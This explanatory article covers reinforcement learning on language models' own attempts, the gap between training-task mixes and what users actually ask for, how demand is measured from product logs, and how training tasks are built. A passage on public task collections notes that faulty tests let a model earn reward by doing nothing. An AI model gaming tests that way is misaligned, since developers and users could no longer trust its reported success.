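# Training language models by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and choosing tasks that match what users want

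## What the method is and why the choice of tasks matters

Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts trains language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply the method after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge of language, code and facts, but does not make it dependable at completing tasks.

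According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, the current wave of such training began with OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since extended the training to office work such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. For each new kind of work, someone has to decide what the model should practise.

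### One training cycle

Suppose a calendar program shows a yearly event on the wrong day whenever the event falls on 29 February, and a developer wants a model to learn to fix bugs like this one. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a coding model on 1,000 tasks of this general kind and 700 command-line tasks. Their employer, Surge AI, sells training tasks.

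A task consists of an instruction, a starting situation and a way to score the outcome. Here the instruction is the request to fix the fault, and the starting situation is the program's code at a particular version. The outcome is scored with tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare the result with the correct one. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, because a fix for February should not break March. The model sees the request but not the tests of the new behaviour.

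The environment is whatever the model interacts with while it works. For the calendar fault, it is an isolated computer with the project's files and a command line. For other tasks, it might be a copy of a shopping website or a simulated customer. Barber and Denain point out that people in the industry use "task" and "environment" loosely, partly because a coding environment often contains a single task, while one imitation of Excel can support hundreds.

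The model now starts work. It reads the request and issues a command, perhaps to open a file. The environment returns the file's contents, the model reads them and issues another command, and so on until it stops. One complete run, including the reasoning, the actions and the responses, is an attempt (researchers also say "rollout"). The Cursor Research Team, which builds a coding assistant, writes this out formally in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Let $h_i$ stand for everything that comes before the model's $i$-th action $a_i$: the task $x$, the earlier actions and the responses to them. The model draws $a_i$ at random, with probabilities that depend on this history:

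$$\pi(a_i \mid h_i).$$

The rule $\pi$ that supplies these probabilities is called the policy. It is the model, viewed as a way of choosing what to do next. Because every step involves chance, the model can approach the same task differently on each attempt.

Mehta and colleagues had their model make eight attempts at every task. After each attempt, the grader ran the tests on the files as the model had left them. A grader, which can also be another language model or a person, turns an attempt into a number called the reward. Mehta and colleagues set the reward to the share of the requested checks that passed, so an attempt that passed 3 of 12 scored 0.25. An attempt that broke any behaviour that had worked before scored 0, even if it passed all 12.

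Suppose the eight attempts at the calendar fault score 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.375. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, so that the actions in the three attempts above the average become more likely and those in the other five less likely (the exact formula has several variants). This adjustment counts only the text the model wrote, not the text the tools returned. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that in the simplest version of the method, the final score applies to every action in the attempt, and the model learns nothing until it has produced a solution. A sensible step in a failed attempt therefore becomes less likely along with the mistakes around it, and only training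 on many attempts separates the two.

The adjusted model then makes the next set of attempts. Mehta and colleagues used 16 tasks and 128 attempts per round, and went through their 1,700 tasks about once in 108 rounds. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much longer run, in which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, an early version of the R1 model, for 10,400 steps with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step.

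### How this differs from learning from written answers

The older way to teach a model a task is to show it good answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write the kind of answers they wanted from OpenAI's GPT-3. They assembled about 13,000 prompts for this stage, called supervised fine-tuning, in which training raised the probability of each written answer. They then used reinforcement learning. Contractors ranked the model's outputs, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward.

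Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on fixed answers, while reinforcement learning trains it on answers it produces itself, which change as its ability changes. *TMS* (2026), a paper on combining the two approaches, states this contrast formally. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that a fixed collection can include examples far beyond the model's present level, which can make training unstable, and examples it has already mastered, which teach it little. Unlike a collection of good answers, the model's own attempts also include failures, which training can make less likely.

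Another reason to do without written answers is that human examples of reasoning may limit what a model can learn. DeepSeek-AI's researchers suspected this, so they gave R1-Zero no such examples and rewarded it for correct final answers in the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The researchers trained the full R1 model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. Most developers likewise combine training on examples with reinforcement learning.

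Written answers still have the advantage that they can show a model something it would never have produced. If nearly every attempt at a task earns zero reward, common reinforcement learning algorithms make no progress on it, according to *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025). An interviewee told Barber and Denain that supervised fine-tuning is also more practical when good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

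When a model learns from its own attempts, the human work shifts to preparing the tasks and the graders. Experts wrote the requests and tests that Mehta and colleagues used. Other models can do part of this work. For programming-contest problems without public test data, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases, then kept the cases that distinguished correct solutions from faulty ones. Developers still have to choose which tasks to include. Sutskever contrasted this with pre-training, where they hardly had to ask what data to use because the answer was all of it. He suspected that developers, wanting good scores on release day, often take inspiration for their training tasks from the public tests on which others will judge the model. He offered this as a possible explanation for why models do very well on hard tests but then make mistakes in ordinary work.

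### Training tasks and users' tasks

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that training draws task $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that a user's next task is $x$. User demand, $q$, also includes tasks that people would bring if the model could do them.

The distribution $p$ depends on how often training draws each task, so a type of task can have a larger or smaller share of $p$ than of the available prompts. General requests such as writing, editing and role-play made up about 66,000 of the roughly 146,000 prompts that DeepSeek-AI lists for R1's reinforcement learning. But the second of R1's two reinforcement learning stages included general requests only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, so their share of $p$ in that stage was well below their share of the prompts.

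Now write $r(x,y)$ for the reward that attempt $y$ earns at task $x$, and $s_\pi(x)$ for the average reward of model $\pi$ over many attempts at $x$. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $s_\pi(x)$ is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Training tries to raise

$$J_p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] = \sum_x p(x)\, s_\pi(x).$$

In words: pick a task in the proportions that training uses, let the model attempt it, note the reward, and average over many repetitions. Users experience

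$$J_q(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] = \sum_x q(x)\, s_\pi(x),$$

which is the average success when the tasks arrive in the proportions in which people bring them. The success rates in the two sums are identical, and only the weights differ. A task that training never draws has $p(x)=0$ and adds nothing to $J_p$, however often users ask for it. Its success rate can still change, but only as a side effect of training on something else.

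The formulas simplify in two ways. First, they omit the penalty that many developers subtract for moving too far from the starting model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) includes this penalty in its version of the training average, but Mehta and colleagues left it out. The second simplification is more serious. Both averages use the same $r$, as though the grader and the user agreed about success, but a fix can pass every test and still leave code that its owner dislikes.

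The difference between $p$ and $q$ already affected results before the current wave of reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI and found that about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Classification and question answering, which are common in public research datasets, made up only about 18%. They then trained versions of GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared each with a version trained on contractors' answers. On customers' prompts, judges preferred the FLAN model's output to the contractor-trained model's only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's only 26.8%. All three models learned from fixed answers, so the training method does not explain the result. However, the answers differed in style as well as subject, so the choice of tasks may not fully explain it either.

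A product with a single purpose can have the same problem. The Cursor team compared public coding benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) with requests from its own engineers' working sessions. The median request was 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks. The median solution changed 181 lines of code, compared with only 7 to 10 in two of those benchmarks. In one request, an engineer complained that a job was reported as failed after its retries had succeeded, and pointed to some code and logs. The cause was in a separate tool that translates the code before it runs. The Cursor team therefore trains its model with the same tools that the finished product uses and chooses problems to reflect common uses. Its engineers are not typical of all programmers, so even this is an approximation to $q$.

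The wording of a task can by itself change how often a model succeeds. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that, on calendar tasks built by the company Turing, models succeeded about 90% of the time when the instruction gave a calendar's exact identifier and about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. A developer who used only tasks with exact identifiers would be training the model on an easier version of what people type.

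### One model for many kinds of work

A company that sells only a coding assistant can study its users and bring $p$ fairly close to $q$. A general assistant has to use one set of weights to serve programmers, office workers, people searching for information, writers and customer-service departments. The table gives an invented example in which the model starts with a 50% success rate everywhere.

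| Kind of work | Share of training ($p$) | Share of use ($q$) | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Search | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Office work | 10% | 25% | 55% |
| Writing | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Customer service | 5% | 10% | 50% |

The training average rises from 50% to 72.5%. The average for users rises half as much, to about 61%, and people who want help with writing notice no change. A developer who tracks only the training average would not see this.

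Training mixes, meaning the shares of training that different kinds of task receive, tend to favour tasks that are easy to check. A test can check a program in seconds, whereas a legal memo needs judgment. Paper Instruments, a start-up that trains models for professional work, reports in its announcement *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) that coding consistently has the largest share in published mixes and that most professional work has no automatic check. The company has a product to sell on that premise, but DeepSeek-AI met a similar problem with R1-Zero, which practised only reasoning tasks and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions.

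The kinds of work also differ in structure. In *The Training Grounds*, the engineer Hanchung Lee (2026) distinguishes single questions with one right answer from searches that combine several sources, and from office tasks in which every action changes a database that later steps depend on. Lee argues that a model trained only on single questions will struggle to keep track of a fifty-step procedure. More practice on such questions would raise $J_p$ without teaching the model to do this.

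An experiment by Clay and colleagues shows how closely the effects of training can follow the choice of tasks. They trained OLMo 3, an openly published model, with random rewards, which carried no information about quality. When the tasks were 100 mathematics problems, accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, while scores for general knowledge and following instructions dropped by only two or three points. With 10,000 prompts of mixed kinds, all of these abilities collapsed. No developer would train a product this way, and the effects of useful rewards may well spread further. Mehta and colleagues report that an earlier training run on office work alone also improved a model's coding. The further such side effects spread, the less of $q$ a developer has to cover directly.

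Bringing the two averages together starts with measuring what users ask for. Developers then build tasks, grade the model's attempts, turn the scores into updates and adjust the difficulty to match the model's ability. How to divide training among applications depends partly on how far a model can improve by learning from its own attempts, and on how much practice in one area helps in another. Interactions with real and simulated users provide more training material, and tests on tasks that represent user demand show whether $J_q$ has risen along with $J_p$.

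## Measuring what users ask for

Developers cannot observe all of user demand, $q$, so researchers usually estimate it from a product's log, the record of what people have typed into the product. They draw a sample of requests, sort them by type and calculate each type's share.

### From a log to a set of shares

In July 2025, about 700 million ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations. They excluded deleted conversations and users who gave their age as under 18, were not logged in, or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Because they took only one message per conversation, a message in a long conversation was less likely to be selected than a question asked on its own.

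An automatic tool then removed names and other identifying details, and language models labelled what remained. No researcher read the messages. Published shares could still reveal something about one person if a category were very small, so OpenAI adds random noise to the counts in Signals, the data series that continues this research. If $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of messages from two groups, the published share of the first group is

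$$\frac{A+Z_1}{(A+Z_1)+(B+Z_2)},$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. OpenAI makes the noise large enough that adding or removing any single message would change the probability of any published result only slightly, a guarantee known as differential privacy. Noise of this size hardly affects a large category but can distort a small one. The current version therefore omits figures that rest on 100 or fewer weighted requests, as Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, explains.

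A language model labels each message using a list of categories and some of the conversation before it. OpenAI's main list has 23 categories, grouped into seven topics. A separate classifier decides whether a message is part of someone's job. Its instructions include a request to rewrite a complaint to HR as an example of work and a question about whether ice reduces pimples as an example of non-work.

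The choice of categories can change a result as much as a change in how people use the model. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that an opt-in panel of Americans shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health accounted for 10.2% of conversations when a model picked one main subject for each, but 22% when a classifier checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support. Both figures are valid, but a developer who saw only the first might build half as many health tasks as one who saw only the second.

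With a million messages, chance in the sampling is a minor problem. A category with a true share of 5% would typically come out within a few hundredths of a percentage point of it. Mistakes by the classifier matter much more, especially for rare categories. Suppose that 4% of requests concern coding, and that the classifier recognises 90% of them but also gives the coding label to 2% of all other requests. The measured share is

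$$0.90 \times 4\% + 0.02 \times 96\% \approx 5.5\%,$$

which is more than a third too high. A researcher who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion. If $m$ is the measured share, $s$ the rate of correct recognition and $f$ the rate of false alarms, the true share is $(m-f)/(s-f)$. Finding $s$ and $f$ requires a set of messages that people have labelled by hand, which is awkward when nobody may read the log. Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers on public conversations instead.

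Researchers can also derive the categories from the data. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how each user behaved, then grouped similar descriptions automatically. To check the groups, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another. The participants picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time, against 33% for guessing. This is good evidence that the groups are meaningful, but it doesn't show how often individual conversations are put in the wrong group.

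### Counting requests, people, hours or money

Once every request has a label, the estimated share of type $k$ is

$$\hat q(k) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = k]}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the label of request $i$, the bracket equals 1 if that label is $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight the request receives. Giving every request a weight of 1 counts requests. Dividing by the number of requests that the same person made counts people. The weight can also be the time the work would take a person, or that time multiplied by an hourly wage.

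A made-up example shows how much the answers can differ. In one week, two programmers make 20 coding requests each, three office workers ask for ten documents each, and five other people ask six everyday questions each. Without help, they would need an hour for each coding request, half an hour for each document, and five minutes for each question. An hour is worth $50 to the programmers, $40 to the office workers, and $20 to the others.

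| Kind of request | By requests | By people | By hours | By value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 20% | 70% | 75% |
| Documents | 30% | 30% | 26% | 23% |
| Everyday questions | 30% | 50% | 4% | 2% |

Real products show gaps of similar size. Codex is OpenAI's agent for coding and other work that takes many steps. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), about 17% of active users at organisations outside OpenAI used it, but it produced 63% of those organisations' output tokens (the word fragments in which models write). In the Rutgers panel, health was the main subject of a tenth of conversations, but 49% of people had at least one conversation in which it was a main or secondary subject. Counting people gives more weight to needs that many users have occasionally, while counting tokens gives more weight to a smaller group who hand over long jobs.

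An activity's share also changes when it is measured by time instead of by sessions. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied 207,049 sessions of scientific research in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions but an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time. When asked which activities matter to their results, surveyed scientists ranked gathering data and coming up with ideas higher.

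Economic value is the hardest of these to measure, because logs contain no prices. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) matched each work conversation to the occupation that normally does the task and looked up that occupation's wage. Conversations about better-paid work tended to use more tokens. Marketing managers earn about twice as much per hour as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens, so token counts are an unreliable measure of value. Personal requests also have no wage attached, so a developer who weighted tasks by wages alone would give no weight to a parent's question about a child's fever.

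The share of requests of a given kind also depends on the denominator. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) measured how often ChatGPT users ask for help with tasks that historically belonged to another occupation. These requests made up 16.8% of all work messages but 43.5% of messages specific to an occupation.

The right weighting depends on what the developer wants the users' average, $J_q$, to represent, so more data can't settle the choice. A company that wants as many people as possible to find the product useful has reason to count people, while one that charges for completed work might count hours or value. Comparing several weightings at least shows which kinds of task have weights that depend on the choice.

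### What the largest studies have found

The October 2026 release of Signals covers a million messages from adults for each month from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 of its files. Writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4% of requests. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, rose from 26.1% to 28.1% and has been the largest topic since March 2025. Images and other media grew from 2.0% to 8.8%, while technical help (programming, mathematics and data analysis) fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%.

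A category's share of messages can fall even as people use it more. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that work-related messages more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but their share dropped from 47% to 27% because personal use grew faster. The decline in technical help may also reflect some programmers moving to Codex, which Signals leaves out.

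Changes in method can also look like changes in demand. Work's share of messages was 27% in June 2025 in Chatterji and colleagues' data, and 32.2% in September 2026 in the new release. OpenAI enlarged its sample and recalculated the earlier months for the new release, so the two series cannot be compared directly, and these figures do not show that work use has recovered.

Making decisions was the largest work activity in the United States, with 21.6% of work requests, while working with computers accounted for 6.7% (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*). Giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. This mix differs from what a developer might guess from the tasks that are easiest to check.

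Anthropic's June index classifies conversations by what the user gets from them. In Claude's chat product and Cowork, its tool for office tasks, the most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures exclude Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

The index also shows that usage varies by day, so a short sample can mislead. The share of personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions each used seven days of data, but Anthropic now samples continuously.

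Demand also varies between products. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, whereas an earlier Anthropic study found that it made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Part of this gap arises because the ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages, not just work-related ones. But even if every programming message on ChatGPT had been for work, programming would have made up only about 16% of work messages. The rest of the gap probably reflects who uses each product. A company that trained its model to match a competitor's published figures could badly misjudge what its own users want.

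### Coding requests compared with a benchmark

Broad topics such as "technical help" are too coarse for choosing coding tasks. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, JetBrains researchers Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) studied what people ask of the assistant built into the company's code editors. They collected 4,782 sessions containing roughly 14,000 user messages. They needed only the users' messages, not the code or the assistant's replies, which limited the risk to privacy.

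A language model gave each message one of 16 labels. If a message contained several requests, the model labelled the main one. Some labels cover changes to a program: fixing a bug, adding a feature, writing tests, writing documentation, restructuring code, or converting it to another form. Others cover investigating a failure, planning, explaining the project's code, answering general programming questions, reviewing changes, running commands and analysing data. The last three are for questions about the assistant, greetings and anything else.

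To check the labels, Slinko and colleagues had three models classify the same 100 sessions. Pairs of models agreed on 79.2%, 73.7% and 75.5% of the labels, an average of 76.1%, so all three agreed on between 64% and 74%. Even where models agree, they can share a mistake, and the researchers had no messages labelled by people to measure accuracy against. Differences of a few points between categories may therefore mean little.

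The differences from SWE-Bench Pro are much larger than that. This public benchmark gives a coding agent one detailed problem description and tests the finished code. Slinko and colleagues applied the same classifier to its tasks. The table combines all types other than new features and bug fixes.

| Type of request | Benchmark tasks | User messages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 54.7% | 18.9% | −35.8 |
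| Bug fixes | 39.1% | 25.9% | −13.2 |
| Everything else | 6.2% | 55.2% | +49.0 |

To match the users, the benchmark would have to move 35.8 points of weight away from new features and 13.2 away from bug fixes, or 49% of its total weight. In general, if $b_k$ and $u_k$ are the benchmark's and the users' shares of type $k$, the weight that has to move is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |b_k-u_k| = \tfrac{1}{2}(35.8+13.2+49.0) = 49.0 \text{ points}.$$

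Splitting "everything else" into its 14 types could only increase this number. Reweighting the existing tasks would also be a poor remedy, because each of the few tasks in the last row would have to count almost nine times.

The paper doesn't make it entirely clear which sessions the user shares describe. They appear just after statistics for all 4,782 sessions and just before the paper limits its analysis to sessions with at least three messages, which suggests that they cover all sessions. But according to an appendix, the analysis of request types was restricted to the longer sessions. Both readings cover mostly the same messages. Half of the sessions (50.9%) contain a single message and a third contain at least three, so the longer sessions must supply roughly 10,000 of the 14,000 messages.

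Users also reveal what they want gradually. Their first messages average about 31 words and later ones 16 to 19. A session might begin with a request for a feature, continue with a question about existing behaviour and end with a review. To capture this, Slinko and colleagues describe demand with three distributions: the number of messages per session, the types of request, and the transitions from one type to the next. Write $U_L$, $U_T$ and $U_R$ for these distributions among users and $B_L$, $B_T$ and $B_R$ for the same ones in a benchmark. Their alignment score is

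$$\text{TFAS} = 100\,(S_L\,S_T\,S_R)^{1/3}, \qquad S_k = 1-\mathrm{JSD}_2(U_k,B_k).$$

The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It compares each with their average, $M_k=(U_k+B_k)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}_2(U_k,B_k)=\frac12\sum_j U_k(j)\log_2\frac{U_k(j)}{M_k(j)}+\frac12\sum_j B_k(j)\log_2\frac{B_k(j)}{M_k(j)}.$$

Here $j$ runs over the possible session lengths, types or transitions. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common, so the score runs from 0 to 100. For the three rows of the table, the divergence is about 0.24 and $S_T$ is about 0.76. Even with this score, the benchmark would have to move half its weight to match what users ask for. Slinko and colleagues recommend publishing the three components along with the total. They leave out greetings, questions about the assistant and the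 "other" category, which cannot become coding tasks.

The score multiplies its components, so one complete mismatch brings it to zero. The original SWE-Bench Pro scores 0 because each task has one message, while the target sessions have at least three. Slinko and colleagues rewrote 700 of its 731 public tasks. Splitting each description into three successive messages raised the score to 59.6, and adding 454 questions about the code to 255 of the tasks raised it to 77.8. The original tests still checked the final code.

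The researchers tested four models on the split tasks. Delivering each request in three parts roughly doubled the cost but did not consistently change success rates. For these models, then, the original benchmark was a reasonable guide to whether the code would work but a poor guide to the effort it would take. The rewritten benchmark still leaves out planning and code review because the researchers had no reliable way to check those answers automatically, so the experiment could not show how well the models do either.

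Slinko and colleagues also classified samples from three public collections of coding sessions. SpecStory's sessions come from similar editors and were the closest to those of JetBrains' users, but they contained more planning. In DataClaw, where people share their own sessions, most requests were short instructions to run something. Requests to run commands and to plan dominated SWE-chat. On a set of 64 rewritten tasks, the best version scored only 45.6 against SWE-chat. The collections differ in their users, products and methods of collection, so these comparisons cannot isolate the cause of the differences in requests. They are still evidence against treating any one collection as typical of coding in general.

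Matching the frequencies exactly leaves almost no room for rare requests. A command that deletes files or a review of security code may be uncommon, but a mistake in either can do serious harm. Slinko and colleagues suggest testing such cases separately. For the same reason, a developer may want to give these tasks more weight in training than their share of the log.

### What logs leave out

A log records what people brought to the model, and people learn what to bring. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that someone who wants help with task $x$ actually asks for it. The share of task $x$ in the log is then

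$$\ell(x)=\frac{q(x)\,a(x)}{\sum_{x'}q(x')\,a(x')}.$$

Suppose that people want help equally often with two kinds of task, but 90% of the requests in the log are for the kind the model handles well and 10% are for the kind it usually gets wrong. If a developer copies this split into the training mix, only a tenth of the practice will be on the kind the model gets wrong. The model may then improve slowly at those tasks, and users may continue to avoid asking for them.

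Surveys can reveal some of these missing requests. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, and many respondents named management and judgement as things AI cannot do well. Respondents also thought AI could do more of their work than the logs showed it doing. This gap may exist partly because not everyone in an occupation does every task, and because the survey reached frequent users. We cannot tell from the survey how many of the unrecorded tasks people would give to a better model.

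A product's log omits people who do not use the product. People in computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30% of Anthropic's respondents, similar to their share of Claude usage but far above their 4% share of American jobs. Drivers, cooks and builders were under-represented. One way to find such gaps is to compare tasks with the whole labour market, as some researchers do with benchmarks.

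Business use is often missing for a different reason: companies keep it private. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) cautions that leaving out enterprise accounts and Codex probably understates business and technical use. OpenAI studies its business customers separately, and they differ greatly from one another. The 10% of firms that use AI most produce 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as a typical firm. Outside researchers have even less data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that a few laboratories hold most data on real use, and that public collections lean towards casual conversations.

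Demand also changes as models improve. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues estimated how long the tasks given to Codex would take an experienced person. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI reports that by May more than 70% of users had asked for something that would take a person over an hour, and that people moved to harder tasks as Codex became better at long work. The increase may overstate the change in what people want, since people who make more requests are more likely to include a long one, and many of the users were new. Still, a training mix based on January's log would have given the model little practice in the long jobs that more people were requesting by June. A developer can repeat the measurement often and reserve part of the training mix for tasks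 that are rare in the log.

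## Finding and building training tasks

A usage log can show that 10% of requests concern spreadsheets, but it often contains only the instruction for each task. The users' files stay private, and nobody may have written down what a correct result would look like. Developers either find tasks that come with a starting situation and a way to score the outcome, or build the missing parts.

### Where tasks come from

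The table compares the main sources. Many collections combine several of them, for example by having a model turn real requests into complete tasks.

| Source | Realism | Cost | Scale | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | High when they recreate their own work | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per task | Limited by supervision and checking | Work that experts can describe and check |
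| Software repositories | Real code, often real faults | Low once extraction is automatic | Tens of thousands of tasks | Public projects with good tests |
| Existing questions and documents | Real subject matter, often exam-like questions | Low | Tens of thousands of tasks | Questions with short, known answers |
| User or search logs | Real requests in rebuilt surroundings | Low for instructions, higher for environments | Very large | Current users and what they already ask for |
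| Replicas of workplace software | Depends on how closely the copy behaves like the original | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars per replica | Up to hundreds of tasks per replica | Well-known products and their common functions |
| Generation by models | Depends on the starting material and the testing | A few dollars per task | Hundreds to tens of thousands of tasks | The starting material and the generating model's habits |

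Experts can recreate work that leaves no public record, such as closing a company's monthly accounts, as training tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that writing tasks depends more on knowledge of the field and skill at prompting than on training in machine learning. Surge, Turing and other companies that used to sell mainly labelled data now also supply such tasks.

Software repositories are a cheaper source of tasks because programmers already record problems together with their solutions. When someone fixes a fault in a public project, the record often includes a description of the fault, the code before and after the fix, and tests. A developer can restore the old code, hide the tests and give the description to a model. Other developers create the faults themselves. SWE-smith inserted bugs into working programs and kept the tests that caught them, which produced more than 88,000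 tasks. In Li and colleagues' CLI-Gym, agents break working command-line environments so that another model can practise repairing them.

In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* announced about 365,000 tasks in a common format. The company, which sells computing and training services, gathered them from 23 existing collections, including some public benchmarks. About 54% are software tasks, 38% are search questions and 8% are command-line tasks. A developer who sampled evenly from these tasks would give a model no practice at writing or at updating customer records. Only one software collection is devoted to investigation and design, and it has 50 tasks. In the JetBrains study of coding assistants, users asked for something other than a new feature or a bug fix in more than half of their messages.

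Many public tasks also turned out not to work. Prime Intellect checked whether the tests in several of the software collections failed on the unchanged code and passed after the original programmer's fix. If tests pass on unchanged code, a model could earn the reward by doing nothing. If they fail after the fix, a correct solution might earn no reward. The company repeated the checks to find tests that pass or fail by chance.

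| Collection | Tasks before checking | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

The last figure also reflects the removal of whole programming languages whose prepared environments were broken. These checks cannot find every fault. For example, tests written for one fix may reject another that works equally well, which is a problem of grader design.

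Existing questions and documents need even less preparation, because someone has already written the answer. PaperSearchQA has about 60,000 questions about biomedical papers, and Terminal-Lego has about 13,800 command-line tasks made from programmers' questions on Stack Overflow. Mathematics problems often need no environment, but one founder told Barber and Denain that practice on mathematics carries over less well to other abilities.

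Training on office work usually requires a replica of the company's system, because a model practising in the real one could send messages to customers or delete their records. The replica has to behave like the original. A researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people have AI quickly write buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. The companies that make the software know its unusual cases best. Zapier, whose product connects more than 9,000 apps, built AutomationBench, a set of 600 automation tasks, according to Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence*. Prime Intellect and the chip maker NVIDIA built another 2,500 tasks to train one of NVIDIA's models on long office procedures.

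Developers increasingly use models to write training tasks, environments and graders. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) cites technical reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and other models as evidence that synthetic data is now the core of reinforcement learning for agents. Those reports do not include the datasets or detailed procedures, so the published pipelines may differ from those used to train the most popular models.

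### One pipeline, step by step

In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe one of these pipelines in detail. They needed tasks for two kinds of agent and found no large public dataset that suited either. One kind handles everyday work such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets through programs like OpenClaw, and the other operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 carry out all five stages of the pipeline. A made-up task about a missing parcel shows what happens at each stage.

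In the first stage, agents propose instructions. Yu and colleagues found that tasks a model invented from nothing tended to be impossible or unoriginal, so they gave the agents reference material. For everyday work, this consisted of ClawHub, a public library of skills for such agents, and tasks from the ZClawBench benchmark. For computer use, it included 22,000 instructions from an existing dataset, posts on the social network X and synthetic files. An agent that finds a skill for handling support email might propose: "A customer says her parcel never arrived. Check our refund policy and update her ticket." Agents add their proposals to a shared database so that others can avoid duplicates.

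Next, agents prune the list. If the researchers want 300 tasks, the agents keep the 300 best and most varied proposals. They prune before building because writing a one-sentence proposal takes much less work than building an environment.

An agent then builds the environment for the task. In the parcel example, it would create a mailbox containing the complaint, a helpdesk with this ticket and others, a refund policy and a set of orders. It also writes a script that scores the outcome, perhaps by checking whether the right ticket now has the right status. It packages everything so each attempt can start from an identical copy.

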